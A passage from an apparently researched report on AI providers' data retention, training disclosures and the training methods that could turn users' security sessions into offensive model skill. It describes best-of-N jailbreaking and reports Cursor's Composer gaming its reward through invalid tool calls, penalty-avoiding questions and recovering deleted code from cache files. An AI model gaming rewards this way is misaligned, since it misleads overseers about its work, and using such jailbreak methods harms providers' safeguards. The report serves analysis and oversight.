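Providers can also store content that they don't train on. Anthropic, for example, logs the parameters and responses of connector calls. GitHub's list of data it may train on includes code snippets shown to Copilot's model, with no exception for code that came through a connector, so it probably covers decompiler output.

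### Flagged sessions and feedback

Even if a user turns training off, Anthropic may use conversations it flags for safety review to detect violations of its rules, including by training models for its Safeguards team. DeleteMe reports that Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and the scores its detection systems gave them for up to seven.

A malware analyst doing honest work is more likely to set off those systems than someone writing a budget, so the exception may cover a much larger share of security sessions than of sessions overall. But training a model to recognise a request for an exploit doesn't necessarily make it better at writing one, and Anthropic describes this use as safeguards work. If Anthropic uses flagged sessions only for that purpose, they improve its detectors and add little or nothing to the next Claude's offensive skill.

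Cursor's Privacy Mode has a similar exception for storage. Model providers may run abuse detectors on a session and store it for investigation if a detector flags it.

Giving feedback can also override an opt-out. If a ChatGPT user who has turned training off clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when someone rates a reply, for up to five years, and may train on it after separating it from the user's ID. An analyst who rates one wrong explanation could therefore make hours of earlier work in the same conversation available for training.

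Claude Code's feedback tools have different rules. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including code, to Anthropic, which keeps it for five years to improve its products and does not rule out training on it. A separate survey asks how the session is going and may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, Claude Code removes recognisable access keys from the raw session log and uploads it. Anthropic keeps that log for up to six months and says it will not train on it.

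### Keeping a session without training on it

Providers keep sessions for reasons other than training, and a long retention period does not by itself give them permission to train. For example, from 9 June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models, its most capable group, even from customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied this requirement to Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and to Claude Fable 5, a widely available version of the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Personal plans did not change, since Anthropic already retained their sessions.

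Anthropic retains this text because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A safety system that discards each request after checking it cannot detect the series. Anthropic deletes the retained text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Staff can read the text only through a controlled process, such as a review of a flagged conversation, and the company logs each access.

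Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described the retained data as "not used for training". Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* stated that the company did not adopt the retention policy in order to train on enterprise data, and that it had never trained on such data without explicit permission and never would. Outsiders cannot check the company's motive, but business customers can hold it to its clear commitment not to train without permission. That commitment does not apply to someone on a personal Max plan who has allowed training, and Anthropic may use that person's Fable sessions like any others.

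The requirement met resistance, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that businesses found the models difficult to use with sensitive information. At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) described as an attempt to match the protections of zero data retention while still policing misuse. A customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the sessions.

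Anthropic had not made the system generally available by the start of December. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal work, though the company can withdraw the arrangement.

OpenAI has faced the same problem. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API but lets approved customers exclude their content from them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving staff access to the text.

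Where a session is stored matters because policies can change. A provider that keeps a session for 30 days could train on it during that time if it broke or changed its promise not to. If only the customer has a stored copy, the provider would have to obtain the session again before training on it.

### Terms for vetted security users

Both companies also give approved security professionals access to models that refuse less often. These users are probably a small share of customers, but their sessions may contain much more offensive technique than most, because this access is meant for work that ordinary safeguards block.

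Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and now also runs the wider *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access includes malware analysis and is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development by organisations. Specialized Access covers high-risk testing of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. Glasswing members keep their existing terms for the models they already use and move to a tier of the new programme for newer models.

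Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. It says the retention is for monitoring misuse, and the requirement does not give it permission to train on the data. Members join through ordinary plans, so the plan probably still determines whether Anthropic may train on their sessions, though Anthropic does not say so. A red team on Claude Enterprise would still be covered by Anthropic's promise to business customers, while a bug hunter with Defense Access on a Max plan would keep whatever training setting they had chosen.

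OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August 2026. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and individuals can apply for it. Red covers more advanced offensive testing and is generally available only to organisations. OpenAI says approval for either tier does not include zero data retention by default.

OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models, even if the user has turned training off. The company says this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, but the permission covers "our models", which could include general ones. Anthropic's rule for flagged conversations is narrower because it refers to models for a safeguards team. OpenAI may intend a similar limit but does not state one, and its permission applies to people it has specifically approved for security work.

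In the Codex app, Daybreak is off by default and has its own switch. The ordinary training setting applies outside Daybreak sessions, so an analyst can use that setting to keep a session out of training, though the model will refuse more requests. The exception mentions only personal accounts, so it appears to leave OpenAI's promise to business customers in place.

The number of individuals involved may be small, since OpenAI requires a paid plan, identity checks and a physical security key, and Daybreak Blue does not reduce refusals on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. But unlike most usage data, these sessions come from people the provider has already checked for a plausible reason to do security work.

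### Bug reports at HackerOne

HackerOne and similar platforms also hold valuable vulnerability reports, which can explain what is wrong, how to reproduce it and why it matters. The platforms also record whether the company that received a report accepted it and how much it paid. HackerOne's chief executive denied in early 2026 that HackerOne had trained its AI agents on these reports, but the dispute continued.

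Critics pointed out that a system can learn from the outcomes of reports without anyone retraining a model. Its operator might store past reports and add the most relevant ones to the model's context when it tests a similar website. The operator could also rewrite the model's instructions, or tell it to try the kinds of attack that had earned rewards most often. CAI's option to load old logs into a new session works similarly.

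A platform could use bug reports to improve its agent without changing the underlying model. If its records showed that online shops often fail to check whether a customer is allowed to view another customer's invoice, the platform could instruct its agent to test for that mistake first. The agent would then find more flaws, perhaps before the people whose reports revealed the pattern. A denial that covered only training would be true, but it would not address much of what worried the bug hunters.

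If a platform keeps the lessons in a database or a set of instructions, its own service improves, but the next general-purpose model gains no offensive skill from them. Deleting a stored report is also much easier than removing what a trained model learned from it. The bug hunters could therefore have a strong complaint about pay and consent even if no model was ever trained on their reports.

### One session under five accounts

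To see how these terms work together, suppose an analyst repeats the password session under each of the accounts below, using GhidraMCP to fetch the decompiled code. Suppose also that nobody rates a reply and no safety system flags the session.

| Account and settings | May the provider train on the session? | What happens to the stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Max, training allowed | Yes, apart from the raw code that arrived through the connector | Anthropic can keep it for 5 years |
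| Personal ChatGPT plan in Codex, training off, Daybreak Blue on | Yes, because the Daybreak exception overrides the setting | A saved chat stays in the user's history until they delete it |
| Copilot Pro, default settings | Yes, including code shown to the model | GitHub announced no fixed period |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on, using a model with zero data retention | No | The model provider does not store it |
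| Claude Enterprise with Fable 5.2, standard terms | No, unless the customer gives permission | Anthropic deletes it after 30 days |

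## What providers disclose about the user data they trained on

Providers publish statements about training data with their models, partly because laws in the European Union and California now require them. These statements are the best public evidence of what providers trained on. Anthropic and OpenAI report training current models on data from users, and Google reports the same in more general terms. None of the three has published how much of that data came from security work.

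### Anthropic's statements, model by model

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) publishes a short description of each Claude model's training data. Its descriptions of user data have changed several times.

| Claude models | Released | User data listed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 to February 2026 | "data from Claude users who have opted in" |
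| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | April to June 2026 | None |
| Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | July to September 2026 | "user data" |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | "may also include" feedback, bug reports and data users permitted |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Feedback, bug reports and data users permitted |

Anthropic last updated these entries on 2 October 2026, before it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

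The phrase "opted in" doesn't always refer to the choice described in the previous section. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, three months before Anthropic introduced that choice. Any users who had opted in by then must have done so some other way, perhaps by sending feedback.

Feedback and bug reports matter more for security work than they may seem to, because a single `/feedback` report can include a whole investigation. Anthropic explicitly lists such reports in the training data for Haiku 5.5. For Sonnet 5.5, it wrote only that the mix "may" include them, although it had already finished training the model and could presumably have checked.

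### The models with no user data listed

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model does not mention user data among the training sources. It lists "publicly available information from the internet", "public and private datasets", and synthetic data from other models. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months later, gives the same list. If the list is complete, Anthropic built its strongest models for attacking software without training directly on any user sessions, and usage data could hardly be a necessary source of offensive skill.

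But the list may not be complete. The term "private datasets" is broad enough to cover user sessions, and when Anthropic stopped listing user data, it also stopped listing data from paid contractors. Yet both system cards describe paid workers who help improve the models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Contractors were evidently still contributing, so Anthropic may have included their work in a broader category, and it could have done the same with user data.

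Users could also have influenced these models indirectly. Anthropic doesn't name the models that generated the synthetic data. If they included Opus 4.6, which Anthropic trained partly on user data, Opus 4.6 could have learned a technique from a user's session and passed it to a newer model through its outputs, even if the newer model's training data contained no user sessions.

On the other hand, the omission may reflect a real change in the training data. Anthropic gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, and of May 2026 for Opus 5, the first model to list user data again. Those dates are consistent with a new training dataset that included users' sessions, but also with someone at Anthropic rewriting a standard paragraph. European law now requires a form with yes-or-no questions, which leaves less room for this kind of doubt.

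### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

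In the part on user data, the provider must answer yes or no to whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other products and services. If it used data from other products and services, it describes them. It also marks whether the data was text, images, audio or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers need not disclose any personal information.

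The form has no field for the amount of user data. Providers give the size of the whole training set, and only in ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that range could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

These gaps make more sense given the purpose of the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says the rule is meant to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A novelist, for example, may want to know whether a developer copied a book, but the form was not designed to show whether a model learned to exploit memory errors.

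Providers were slow to comply. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported no meaningful summaries from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. By 2 December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it had found none. These include Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it trained all three partly on data from users who had opted in.

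The answers to the two questions in Anthropic's published summary for Mythos Preview are a better test of the omission than the system card's general list. But even a "yes" can leave a lot out, as it does in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, an evaluation of that summary, criticises Anthropic for not naming the services it used to collect user data. Without those names, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 on Claude Code sessions or only on ordinary chats.

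### OpenAI, Google and Cursor

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked "No" for training on interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for training on data from its other products. It said that, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra", and gave ChatGPT and Codex as example sources.

The "No" is misleading on its own, but the two answers are consistent if OpenAI counts each model separately. The public could not use GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, so earlier sessions in ChatGPT and Codex involved older models.

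The "No" may also go out of date. OpenAI applies the same summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which probably include GPT-6.2 Astra. People may have been using GPT-6 Astra for weeks before OpenAI trained that version, so its training data could include their sessions. The European Commission expects providers to update a summary when they train a model on additional data.

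AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes words such as "may" for leaving people unsure whether a company did something or only reserved the right to. OpenAI ticked "Yes", which removes most of that doubt for user data in general, but not for Codex, the product more relevant to reverse engineering. OpenAI could have trained on ChatGPT conversations alone and still made the same disclosure.

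Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, is less specific. Google states that it uses data from its products, such as "user chats with Gemini Apps", to train "AI models". This describes the company's general practice, not which model in the family was trained on which chats. Google doesn't mention Antigravity, its coding tool, although "such as" means that data from it could be included. Maynard, who compared several companies' summaries, found that Google had answered only three of the form's six questions about sources, and warns that a blank there means "not stated" rather than "No".

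The tracker has no entry for Gemini 4, but it lists Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, apparently a security model, as missing a summary. Microsoft has published a summary for its MAI Cyber 1 Flash, which AI Accountability Lab gave a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The tracker lists no Cursor models, with or without a summary. But the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, so the absence of Cursor models doesn't show whether Cursor has to publish a summary, let alone whether it trained on its users' sessions.

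### California's law

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers had to post documentation by 1 January 2026 and must do so again before releasing a new system or a substantial modification (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the documentation must cover, among other details, whether the data contains personal or aggregate consumer information, whether the developer used synthetic data, and how and why it cleaned or changed the datasets.

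A model could learn a lot from a security session that contains none of the consumer information on that list, especially since Anthropic separates permitted chats and coding sessions from the user's ID before using them.

A filter that removed attack techniques would seem to belong under the item on cleaning, but OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says only that the company uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. The summary covers all of OpenAI's systems in one short text, which lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This confirms that some user data goes into training but doesn't connect it to any particular model.

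Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's document as more structured than OpenAI's and expects other developers to base their own statements on these two. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that an AI model wrote Anthropic's document. It relies mainly on a detection tool, which can be wrong, but also notes that the PDF's title still contains the word "DRAFT". If Anthropic prepared the document carelessly, a phrase missing from it may not mean much.

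AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* notes an exemption in the law for AI systems focused on security. A developer could therefore have to describe the training data for a general chatbot but not for a model it built to find vulnerabilities.

### What the statements leave out

None of these statements gives the share of user data that came from security work or the stage of training at which user data entered. Google comes closest to giving the stage, because it separates pretraining data from the instruction, reinforcement learning and preference data it used afterwards. However, it describes user chats elsewhere in the form and doesn't assign them to either stage.

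Providers describe their filtering in equally general terms. Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification". Classification could mean removing conversations about exploits or picking out the best code. OpenAI describes filtering for quality, safety, personal information and illegal content. Google gives pornographic, violent and child sexual abuse material as examples of what it may remove. None of them mentions malware or exploit code. A filter for illegal content would probably let much of that code through, because security researchers often write and share exploits lawfully.

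Knowing the stage matters because a small amount of data can have more effect at one stage of training than at another. For example, the user prompts in the CAI Dataset total about 4 billion tokens. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra, so a collection that size would be less than 0.04 per cent of the total. It might have little effect if spread through pretraining, but it would be a very large dataset for supervised fine-tuning.

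A developer could fill most of these gaps with a few totals.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| User sessions and tokens used, by product | Whether coding tools contributed, or only chat |
| Share classed as security work, with the classifier's error rates | How much relevant material there was |
| Security sessions removed by each filter | How much of it remained |
| Tokens from the remaining sessions at each training stage | How strongly they could have influenced the model |
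| Score difference between models trained with and without them | The counterfactual effect |

Suppose a developer reported training on 40 million coding sessions. Outsiders would learn little from that total. If the developer added that 40,000 of the sessions were security work, that filters had removed another 360,000 security sessions, and that all 40,000 were used in reinforcement learning, outsiders could begin to judge whether the effect on the model's offensive skill was likely to be large.

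The error rates are essential because security work is probably rare. If 1 per cent of sessions are security work and the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, about two thirds of the flagged sessions will be ordinary programming, even if the classifier catches every real one. A developer that counted the flagged sessions would greatly overstate how much security work it had.

A provider could report these figures without publishing anyone's prompts, code or name. Very small counts could still reveal information about users, for example if only a dozen sessions came from a programme whose members are publicly known. The provider could report those counts as "fewer than 1,000", much as the EU form already uses ranges for training set size.

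## How usage becomes a training signal

A stored session changes a model only if the developer turns it into something that training can use. The developer can train the model to copy parts of the session, train it on comparisons between better and worse answers, score its actions by how the user reacted, or rebuild the task for later models to practise on. These methods differ in how much of an analyst's skill they can pass on.

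| Route | What enters training | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The context and the work the user ended up with | Producing the same work in the same context |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to one request, and the user's choice | Answers like the chosen one |
| Reinforcement learning on reactions | The model's action and a score for what the user did next | Actions that users keep or approve |
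| Practice environments | The task, its files and an automatic check | Attempts that pass the check |

### Imitation of successful sessions

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation system for CodeBuddy, a coding tool that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use each day. When the model suggests code, the system records the text on either side of the cursor. It waits until the user changes that surrounding text or moves to another file, then treats the code between the two sides as the right answer, whether the user accepted, rewrote or ignored the suggestion. A second model trims the answer to the length of a single suggestion, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the first model to write it there.

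The team trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 of these examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent, so the higher acceptance rate did not come just from the model suggesting less. But the team kept changing how it extracted, checked and mixed the examples during those months, so the users' corrections may account for only part of the gain.

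A developer could treat a security session the same way. In the password example, the model's script failed until the user explained that the number changes after every fourth character. The developer could cut the failed script and the explanation from the trace, then train the model to write the working script straight after the opening instruction. The model would learn to do unprompted what an expert had to point out. None of the providers' training statements describes doing this with security sessions, but the method would work on them as it does on ordinary code.

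Some filters would make usage data less likely to train offensive skill. Dong and colleagues remove credentials and "malicious patterns". They also give less weight to edits that a language model rates as very improbable, because these often come from someone pasting in a large block. An unusual exploitation technique could also get a low probability because the model has not learned it yet, so a filter meant to reduce noise could give less weight to the most expert work.

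### Preference pairs

Developers often use preference pairs to train a reward model. A standard formula links the model's scores to people's choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

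A user who rejects a suggestion and moves on leaves one bad answer with nothing to compare it to, so ordinary use yields fewer pairs than one might expect. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of a Cursor training system and notes that each live request produces one answer and one reaction. This rules out a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

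Preference pairs arise when someone asks for a second attempt or edits the first. An analyst might reject an exploit script that only crashes a test program and accept a later one that gains control of it. A model could learn from the pair which script is better, though the pair doesn't include an explanation of what was wrong with the first. If the analyst repaired the script by hand, the preferred answer would contain their work, and a model could learn about as much from the pair as from imitation.

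### Reinforcement learning on user reactions

A single user reaction can also serve as a score. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trained Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether people accepted its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent.

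A policy-gradient method turns such rewards into changes to the model. Its basic formula is

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

- θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with those weights.
- ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
- s is the state, meaning everything the model receives before it acts, such as the code and the conversation so far.
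- a is the model's action, such as a suggestion, a command or a reply.
- π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s, and log is the natural logarithm.
- R(s, a) is the reward for that action in that state.
- E is the average over the states that come up and the actions the model takes in them.

Training moves the weights a small step in the direction ∇J(θ). This makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely, and a larger reward has a larger effect.

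The average covers only actions the current model took, so Cursor needed fresh data after every update. Releasing a new version of Tab and collecting the next batch took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If that 28 per cent is a relative increase, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). On these figures, Tab had mostly learned when to show nothing, which helps a programmer concentrate but adds little to the model's skill.

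RLinf reports a larger improvement on code completion, where the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, passing the score of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But another AI model did the scoring in place of real users, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce what that model scores highly.

### Cursor's loop for Composer

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that each cycle gathers billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. Cursor then updates the model's weights and tests the new version, including on CursorBench, its own set of programming tasks. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases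 it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day. Because the cycle is short, the model being trained stays close to the one that produced the data, as the formula requires. Each batch has to be large because users' reactions are a noisy measure of quality.

Cursor tested the method by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 in ordinary use. With the improved version, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 per cent more, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. The loop seems able to improve a model already in use, but the first two changes are small, and an edit can persist because it was easy to make.

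The loop also taught Composer to game its reward in two ways. First, Cursor initially discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Without a fix, this would have sharply reduced the number of edits. Cursor caught it through monitoring and changed the reward.

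A reward for kept edits is poorly suited to security work. Programmers keep an edit because it does what they wanted, while a penetration tester may delete a working exploit as soon as the test is over. The reward favours finding the cause of a bug, a skill attackers also need, but it doesn't directly favour working attacks. Rewarding an analyst's satisfaction would come closer to doing so, though an analyst can be satisfied with a plausible finding that is wrong, or with a report that a program has no flaws. These are inferences from how the reward works, since Jackson and colleagues report no security results.

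The tests before each release could also miss a gain in offensive skill. Cursor describes them as checks for things the new version does worse, so a model that has improved at exploitation would pass. Small gains could build up over many versions before anyone ran a cyber evaluation.

Cursor has since described training on its data on a much larger scale. Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, trained Grok 4.5, which was released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering how developers and agents work with code and tools. Fine-tuning normally needs far less data, so a large share of it was probably used in pretraining. Repeated conversation history may account for many of the tokens. Cursor added new safeguards because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, but it does not attribute those capabilities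 to user data. The company also admitted that a snapshot of its own codebase was accidentally included in the training data, so even a developer can lose track of what a model is trained on.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build.

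### What happens to an expert's correction

The policy-gradient formula suggests that a loop like Composer's teaches the model little of an expert's own method, because the action, a, is always something the model did. When the analyst in the password example types that the number changes after every fourth character, that sentence becomes part of the next state, s. Rewarding the model's next actions can make it better at using such advice, but does little to help it work without the advice unless it sometimes finds the pattern by itself and is rewarded for it. Training the model to imitate the corrected session should teach it more of the expert's method, because the training target can include a step the model never tried.

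Newer methods also use the content of the correction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates an evaluative signal, which scores the model's last action as +1, −1 or 0, from a directive signal, which shows how the action should have been different. In the password example, a judge model would score the failed script −1 and turn the analyst's sentence into a short hint. The system would then give the model that hint, measure how the probability of each token in its answer changed, and train the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

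Cursor used a related technique to train Composer 2.5, with hints it constructed itself. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that when an attempt includes hundreds of tool calls, one bad call hardly affects the final reward. A hint at the point of the mistake provides a more precise training signal. A long penetration test has the same problem, since success at the end does not show which of several hundred commands mattered.

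Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take the signal straight from the user's next message. They score each token by

A_i = log π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)

where y_i is the i-th token of the model's answer, y_<i is the part of the answer before it, x is the earlier conversation and o is the user's follow-up. A token gets a positive score if it becomes more likely once the model has the follow-up, and a negative score if it becomes less likely. That score, A_i, then takes the place of the reward R in the policy-gradient formula.

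Kleine Buening's team trained several small models on about 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved at following instructions but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. These models seem to have learned more from the users' messages about what people wanted than about how to solve difficult problems.

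A correction can teach a lasting skill only if the model also has the evidence behind it. In the password example, the decompiled code contained the line the model had overlooked, so training could teach it to read such loops more carefully. If the provider had removed the code, as Anthropic says it does with raw connector content, the same training would reward the model for guessing that the number changes every four characters, a guess that would be useless on the next program.

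### Turning tasks into practice environments

A developer can also discard most of the session and keep the task. A model repeatedly attempts the original request from the same starting files, and an automatic check grades each result. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training of this general kind in close imitations of real Cursor sessions. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares their rewards. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and three of ten attempts succeed. Subtracting the average of 0.3 gives each success a score of 0.7 and each failure −0.3. If all ten fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

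Usage can guide this training even if no user's text goes into it. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose training tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product, and it built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. Developers can also simulate users. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, to build profiles of how people respond to an agent, and a model then plays those users as the training data is prepared. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, a weakness of practice environments that simulated users address.

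Many security tasks suit this route because they have a clear result. A developer could keep just the small program from the password session, plus a check that the model finds the right string. A bug hunter's session might supply a vulnerable version of a program and a check that the model can read a protected file. The model would earn its reward only by breaking in, so this route can reward offensive skill directly. A session could therefore add more skill by supplying a good target than by supplying text to copy, though this is again an inference.

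Developers can also build practice environments without users' sessions. To make tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the original tests passed. On one task, the model found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover part of a deleted function. On another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor treated both as reward hacking and diagnosed them with monitoring tools. Both are also reverse-engineering techniques, and the model used them while training on ordinary programming tasks.

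Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at what it could already do. One test counts a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. If training only made known solutions more frequent, the average success rate might rise while this best-of-K score stayed flat. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both rose and concluded that training had widened the range of problems the model could solve.

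That evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that solves a task in 1 per cent of attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. If training raises the success rate to 20 per cent, that chance becomes 83 per cent, even though the model could already find the solution. But whichever side of the debate is right, an exploit that works one time in five is much more useful to an attacker than one that works one time in a hundred.

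Tool output can also provide a training signal. *ECHO* (2026), which is separate from Tencent's project of the same name, trains an agent to predict what the terminal will print after each command and also rewards successful attempts. Starting from Qwen3-8B, this worked as well as reinforcement learning that began with expert demonstrations. The agent generated its own terminal sessions, but a developer could also train a model to predict the output in recorded sessions. Tool output makes up much of a security trace, so the trace might teach a model how programs respond to an attack even if the user contributed very little.

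### Distillation from other developers' logs

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, usually a weaker model on a stronger one's. In its classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A log normally contains only the tokens the teacher wrote, so a developer with only logs usually trains the student to imitate those tokens.

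Cursor and SpaceXAI did something similar with their own models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says they had Grok 4.5 regenerate the session traces for fine-tuning Grok 4.6 and used model-based checks to remove problematic traces. A technique from a user's session could have reached Grok 4.6 this way, just as one could reach a model through Anthropic's synthetic data.

The logs can also come from another company's model. Kleine Buening and colleagues used conversations containing answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to train models from other developers. Their method learned from the users' follow-ups instead of copying OpenAI's answers.

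Records of coding agents at work are easy to obtain. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes almost 18,000 public sessions from developers who had turned on a third-party logging tool, which can record Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents. More than 6,600 of the sessions include the model's reasoning. In the release that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed, 82.9 per cent of the sessions came from Claude Code. The data's licence allows reuse with attribution. The sessions in *AgentLogs* also came from public repositories, but developers did not have to opt in.

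Third-party security logs, such as the CAI Dataset, could be especially useful to a developer trying to catch up on offensive skill. They can include a strong model's commands in order, the tools' output and whether the attack worked. The developer could automatically select the successful sessions and train a weaker model to imitate them. Users would already have gotten the stronger model to attempt the attacks, so the developer would not have to. The sessions may also include users' corrections, which could teach the weaker model something the stronger one did not know.

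An analyst's privacy settings with the model provider do not control these copies. The stronger model's safeguards also do not automatically carry over to the student model. If the logs contain only attacks that the stronger model carried out, the student gets examples of the skill but not of when to refuse.

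## What training on offensive sessions does to a model's skill

Training a small model on records of hacking exercises can make it much better at similar exercises. Several research teams have shown this by testing the same model before and after training. However, the records came from practice challenges, and other AI models produced most of them, so the experiments don't show that users' sessions have raised offensive skill in any deployed product.

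### Imitating successful attempts
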